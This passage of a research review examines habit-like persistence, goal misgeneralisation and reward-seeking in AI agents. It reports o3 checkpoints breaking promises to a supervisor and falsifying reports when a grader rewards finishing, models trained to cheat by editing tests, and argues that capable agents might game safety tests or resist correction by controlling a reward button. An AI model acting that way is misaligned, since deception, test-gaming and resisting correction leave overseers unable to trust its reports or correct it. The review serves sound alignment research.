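Training can reduce the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on terminal tasks raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on original tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on altered ones. When altered tasks made up half of the training set, success on new altered tasks reached 27.6 per cent, with almost no loss on the original ones. Pairing each altered task with its original raised this to 29.5 per cent, and also requiring the agent to label each action with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised it to 37.9 per cent. (Paglieri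 and colleagues likewise had to train their agent before it used written plans well.) On a harder task set, mixing in the paired tasks raised success on altered tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent, so the model's general ability still limited its performance.

### Revising a rule the agent has worked out

An agent can also form a belief about its environment during a session and then fail to update it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in roles such as production planner. In each case, the agent receives eight numbers and chooses one of four actions, ranging from no intervention to a strong one. A hidden rule based on three of the eight numbers determines which action is best. The agent can work out the rule by inventing test cases and seeing what reward each action would bring. After the fifth, sixth or seventh of 12 batches, the rule changes without notice.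 One of the three numbers is replaced by one of the other five, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses.

The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Over 256 sessions, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 53. The other five models scored below 40. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

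An agent that had not yet run new tests could not have avoided the first drop, so the incomplete recovery is better evidence of inflexibility. The agents also reported, before the change and at the end, which numbers they thought mattered and in which direction. The two reports were identical in 36 per cent of sessions. Agents identified 33.5 per cent of the replacements but only 10.8 per cent of the reversals. This gap is partly due to the scoring, because a reversal counted only if the agent gave the correct direction in both reports.

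In one session as production planner, GPT-6 Sol kept an old belief despite evidence against it. After the change, it correctly replaced one number in its rule. It also ran two tests that differed only in the trend of the production line's output. Comparing them would have shown that this trend now had the opposite effect, but GPT-6 Sol still reported the old direction at the end.

### Stored lessons that bring errors back

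Many agents keep notes between sessions, so a routine can outlast the context in which it formed. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared four kinds of memory. One stored records of past attempts, another stored lessons that a language model drew from them, and a third stored both. The fourth stored only records, but new lessons were written for a task when they seemed useful and deleted afterwards. Three open models used each kind in a household text game, an online shop and a set of science experiments. The models went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and were tested on separate tasks after each round.

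At the end, agents that deleted their lessons succeeded on 59.9 per cent of test tasks on average. Agents with only records succeeded on 53.5 per cent, those with both records and lessons on 49.3 per cent, and those with only lessons on 49.0 per cent. In a more direct comparison, the same system either kept or deleted the lessons it wrote. Keeping them lowered success in the household game from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent for Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

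The researchers suggest that errors can perpetuate themselves. A faulty lesson leads the agent to take faulty actions, which it stores in memory and later draws the same lesson from. Deleting the original lesson would not break this cycle, because the agent could relearn it from the stored actions. The process resembles a habit that strengthens with repetition.

The evidence for this cycle is indirect. The researchers flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from attempts that had used a flagged lesson. But task difficulty could produce the same pattern, since agents might retrieve the same lessons for difficult tasks and fail more often whatever the lessons said. In a separate test on 30 tasks, agents given deliberately wrong lessons succeeded on 20 per cent, compared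 with 23 per cent without lessons, a difference of about one task. Because the environments never changed, the study covers persistent errors but not lessons that were once correct and have gone out of date.

### Habit, failure to notice or failure to explore?

Persistence counts as habit-like only if the agent has information about the change and keeps its old choice anyway. In these studies, agents also failed because they did not understand what had changed or did not look for an alternative.

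When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, agents recovered between 59 and 82 per cent of the lost performance, and 72 per cent on average. The same weights produced a different strategy once the instructions mentioned the change, so much of the original drop came from failing to discover it rather than from a stubborn habit. But these agents had the information from the start and never had to abandon a plan halfway.

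Agents that notice a problem do not always change their strategy. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 had each recognised the alteration in about 80 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker agents more often retried what had failed. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap between noticing and acting when tools return plausible but wrong answers. Across 14 models, agents adopted 68 per cent of corrupted web-search results, even though their written reasoning sometimes questioned a result or contained the correct answer.

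Other failures come from poor exploration. In an earlier test with 4,450 functions, *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) disabled the first suitable function that an agent called, always leaving another way to the answer. Models such as GPT-4o often failed to find it, even when they had few functions to choose from. More exploration does not necessarily help. When *AdaExploreBench* forced seven of its models to run more tests, their average score fell by 1.4 points, which is not a significant change. When it instead left all earlier cases and results in the context, the average rose by 10.3 points. The agents could learn from good evidence but often chose uninformative tests.

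DeepSeek's behaviour in the scheduling task comes closest to a habit in the strict sense. In 12 of 16 runs, at least 80 per cent of its calls went to B just before C replaced B. Whenever it left out C in these runs, it went back to B, even though B now failed every time. In a few extra runs, failed tools gave clearer feedback by returning a message that they were temporarily unavailable, but neither DeepSeek nor GPT-5.5 became more accurate. MiMo's failures look different because it had settled on B in only two of 16 runs, so it usually had no habit of calling B.

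DeepSeek's runs settled on different groups depending on what they tried early on, so the particular routine was in the context. The tendency to stay with it presumably came from the weights. One added instruction overrode that tendency, so it was a weaker habit than an overtrained rat's lever pressing. The test was also different, because Ye made the tools fail, whereas a devaluation test would leave them working but make their results worthless to the user.

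## Does a trained policy pursue reward or repeat what was rewarded?

An agent that keeps calling a broken tool is repeating something that used to work. Reinforcement learning might instead produce an agent that works out what currently earns reward and does that. Such an agent would drop a routine as soon as it learned that something else now earned the reward, but it would also exploit a faulty reward. Researchers disagree about which kind of agent training tends to produce.

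### What does reward do to a network?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become the agent's goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing trash, the bin and its own arm, so training strengthens responses such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a choice aimed at doing so.

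Turner argues that a trained agent need not pursue reward just because training selects agents that collect a lot of it, since training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Some algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume much more exploration than a real agent can do.

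In comments on the essay, critics argued that an agent that understands the world well can get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded, so training should favour this strategy. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by predicting which answer the rater will like. If raters prefer a convincing wrong answer in 5 per cent of cases, a model that predicts them perfectly gets the best rating every time, while one that always answers correctly gets it 95 per cent of the time.

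Turner accepts that if an agent thinks about reward before acting and the action is rewarded, training will strengthen that kind of thinking. Training on many different tasks could reinforce this thinking, because it may be useful in all of them, while a maze-solving skill is strengthened only in mazes. The two sides disagree about whether such thoughts occur early enough, and help enough, to become the agent's main motive. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods and had not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, which have already read about rewards and graders.

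### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence comes from agents that had no such knowledge. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and was the only source of reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

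In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When the coin is moved to test for this, an agent may still pick it up by accident, so the experimenter needs a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

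Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels largely solved the problem in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to pursue the coin anywhere if its position varied within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. Mazes required more variety. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese moved, and agents kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area in training.

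An agent's parts can also learn different things. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates value, learned to favour a location. So speaking of "the goal" of such an agent may be misleading.

### A wrong goal or a learned route?

An agent that runs past a coin may be heading for the end of the level or repeating movements that used to end in reward. Moving the coin can't show which, because the agent would ignore it in either case. The experimenter also has to block the usual route while leaving the old destination reachable. The table applies both changes to a maze in which the cheese was always in the corner during training.

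| Change | Learned a route | Learned to reach the corner | Learned to reach the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| The cheese moves | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner | Gets the cheese |
| A wall blocks the usual route | Gets stuck | Finds another way | Finds another way |

The maze agents faced a new layout in every episode, so they cannot have memorised one sequence of turns. The CoinRun levels also varied, but a simple rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles" would work in almost all of them, even if the agent weren't aiming for any destination.

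Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a formal test. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following some fixed policy:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(goal) × P(path | goal)

P(path | device) = Σ P(policy) × P(path | policy)

"Device" is their term for a system that follows a policy without pursuing a goal. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the new situation but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula.

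Suppose a path passes ten junctions with two exits each, which allows 1,024 sequences of turns. If every sequence is equally likely in advance, the device formula gives the path a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that there are 50 equally likely destinations, only one of which lies at the end of this path, and that an agent heading there would take this path 80 per cent of the time. The agent formula then gives 0.8/50, or 1.6 per cent, which is about 16 times higher, so the goal explains the path better. But this result depends on which policies the experimenter considers plausible. If "always turn towards the top right" had a prior probability of 5 per cent and produced the same path, the device would be the better explanation.

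Even a clear result for the goal would show only that the agent can find new routes to a destination, not that it would abandon the destination if the reward there disappeared. Like the Sokoban agent described earlier, it could choose its routes flexibly while its choice of destination remained habit-like.

### Easier games, worse scores

Some trained agents' failures look less like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that should make them easier or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player.

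About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version. Their average scores clearly rose in 13 games and fell in two. The agents' scores dropped sharply in most games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle. When the researchers made the opponent stand still while the ball approached the agent, this cue stopped working. Images showing which parts of the screen influence the agent would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

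Unfamiliar images explain only some of the failures. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions coped well with changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores considerably. The comparison with people also favours people, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game and the agents could not.

These results fit Turner's account. Reward strengthened whatever cues and movements had preceded it, including the opponent's paddle. But they provide little evidence about whether a more capable agent would pursue reward. An Atari agent that sees only the screen has no way to learn that a training process exists, so it could hardly aim to do well in one.

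### Training where the goals come apart

Training puts little pressure on an agent to change its goal if the agent rarely meets situations in which that goal and the intended one differ. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce that agent.

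To fix this, they let an adversary choose the mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep presenting mazes where this matters, which raises the possible loss from 0.01 to 1. They prove that an agent within 0.01 of the best result under an ideal adversary is also within 0.01 of the best result for any mix of the available mazes.

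Real adversaries are not ideal. Agents trained on random mazes reliably pursued the cheese only once it was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of the mazes, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The strongest combination succeeded in all three of the researchers' environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible outside simple simulations. When the same adversary had to estimate that return in a harder game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary random training.

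The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes. It can teach an agent to pursue the cheese instead of the corner, but if the reward is wrong in rare cases, the adversary may find them and train the agent on the incorrect reward.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A language model can know that a grader, usually an automated program, scores its work during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one selected example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model gave an even one after stray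 text showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Such examples are hard to interpret, because a capable model may recognise a grader's preference in its prompt as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world where the grader rewards one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might want list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users might want ordinary loops. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences.
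2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.
4. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap.

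The tests need to describe an opposing party's preference as well because models infer one party's preference from another's. Early tests described only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then switched to comprehensions after learning that European law required them, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law.

The team tested four checkpoints, comparing the grader's influence on the model with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become better at learning from documents or more obedient in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on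 the other two, and the evidence comes from a single training run.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose motives they knew more about. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had evidently learned something broader than how to edit them. The effect may have been smaller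 in Kimi partly because the documents were about OpenAI's grader.

### When honesty depends on the grader

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the work without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, as a percentage.

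| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. Before reading any documents, the late model already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time. The documents made it mostly honest, but only when they described the grader as favoring honesty. A second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

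### A devaluation test for language models

The experiment closely resembles outcome devaluation. The documents change what the model knows about reward without letting it practise the tested behaviour, much as experimenters make food unattractive to a rat while the lever is absent. Like the rats, the model then gets no feedback during the test. But the documents change which action earns the grader's approval, not the value of that approval. In that respect, the experiment is closer to swapping the outcomes of two levers.

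By this standard, the late checkpoint's promise-breaking is not a habit, because it changes when the model's beliefs about reward change. Turner's trash-collecting robot would not adjust in this way. Turner's mechanism could still have produced this sensitivity to beliefs about reward if reasoning about the grader often preceded reward during training. On tasks designed to bring out such reasoning, two o3 checkpoints explicitly reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

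A small gap is much harder to interpret and does not prove that a model acts from habit. Suppose a model follows the grader on 40 per cent of tasks, the user on another 40 per cent and its usual style on the rest. Because the grader and the user prefer opposite styles, the two effects cancel and the gap is zero, even though the model follows one of their preferences on 80 per cent of tasks. Another pair of copies could reveal this, one in which the grader and the user both prefer comprehensions and one in which both prefer loops.

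| What the model follows | Gap when grader and user disagree | Gap when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 80%, usual style 20% | 80 | 80 |
| User 80%, usual style 20% | −80 | 80 |
| Grader 40%, user 40%, usual style 20% | 0 | 80 |
| Usual style 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even zeros in both columns would be inconclusive, because Højmark and colleagues found that models could sometimes state a preference from the documents when asked but did not recall it while programming. The experimenter would also need evidence that the model had used the information in some other choice during the same kind of task.

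### What each answer means for safety

A reward-seeking model can be easy to redirect, as the fall from 87 to 9 per cent shows. But it behaves well only as long as it believes a grader wants it to. It may do well in safety tests because it recognises what they reward, then behave differently where nobody is checking. Punishing its bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders look for.

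A model with stable good habits would be safer when the reward is wrong. Suppose a faulty grader would reward a model for editing its tests, but the model tries this only once in a million attempts. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, the model has only about a 10 per cent chance of ever editing the tests, so training will probably never strengthen that behaviour. A reward-seeking model that guessed the flaw could exploit it on the first attempt.

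The same stability makes bad habits hard to correct, especially when they appear only in situations that training leaves out. Developers can penalise a bad habit that appears often in training. But the CoinRun agent's tendency to run past the coin never reduced its reward in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level. More training on the same levels would have left the tendency unchanged, much as the maze agents of Brown and Young kept their old preferences while learning a new goal.

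A capable agent with a goal of its own could also resist correction deliberately. Turner expects that an agent that cares about putting trash away would avoid the reward button, since pressing it could change what the agent cares about. Avoiding the button would protect a good goal. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, points out that such an agent would probably want to control the button, to prevent changes it did not endorse. If its goal were bad, the agent would work against the people trying to correct it.

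Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives between these cases, close to reward-seeking, are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could measure the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise may mean that the grader has begun to reward something the model thinks its developers do not want. They have not yet shown that this works as an early warning. A low gap would not rule out a harmful habit, so developers would still need tests that change the situation, as moving the coin did.
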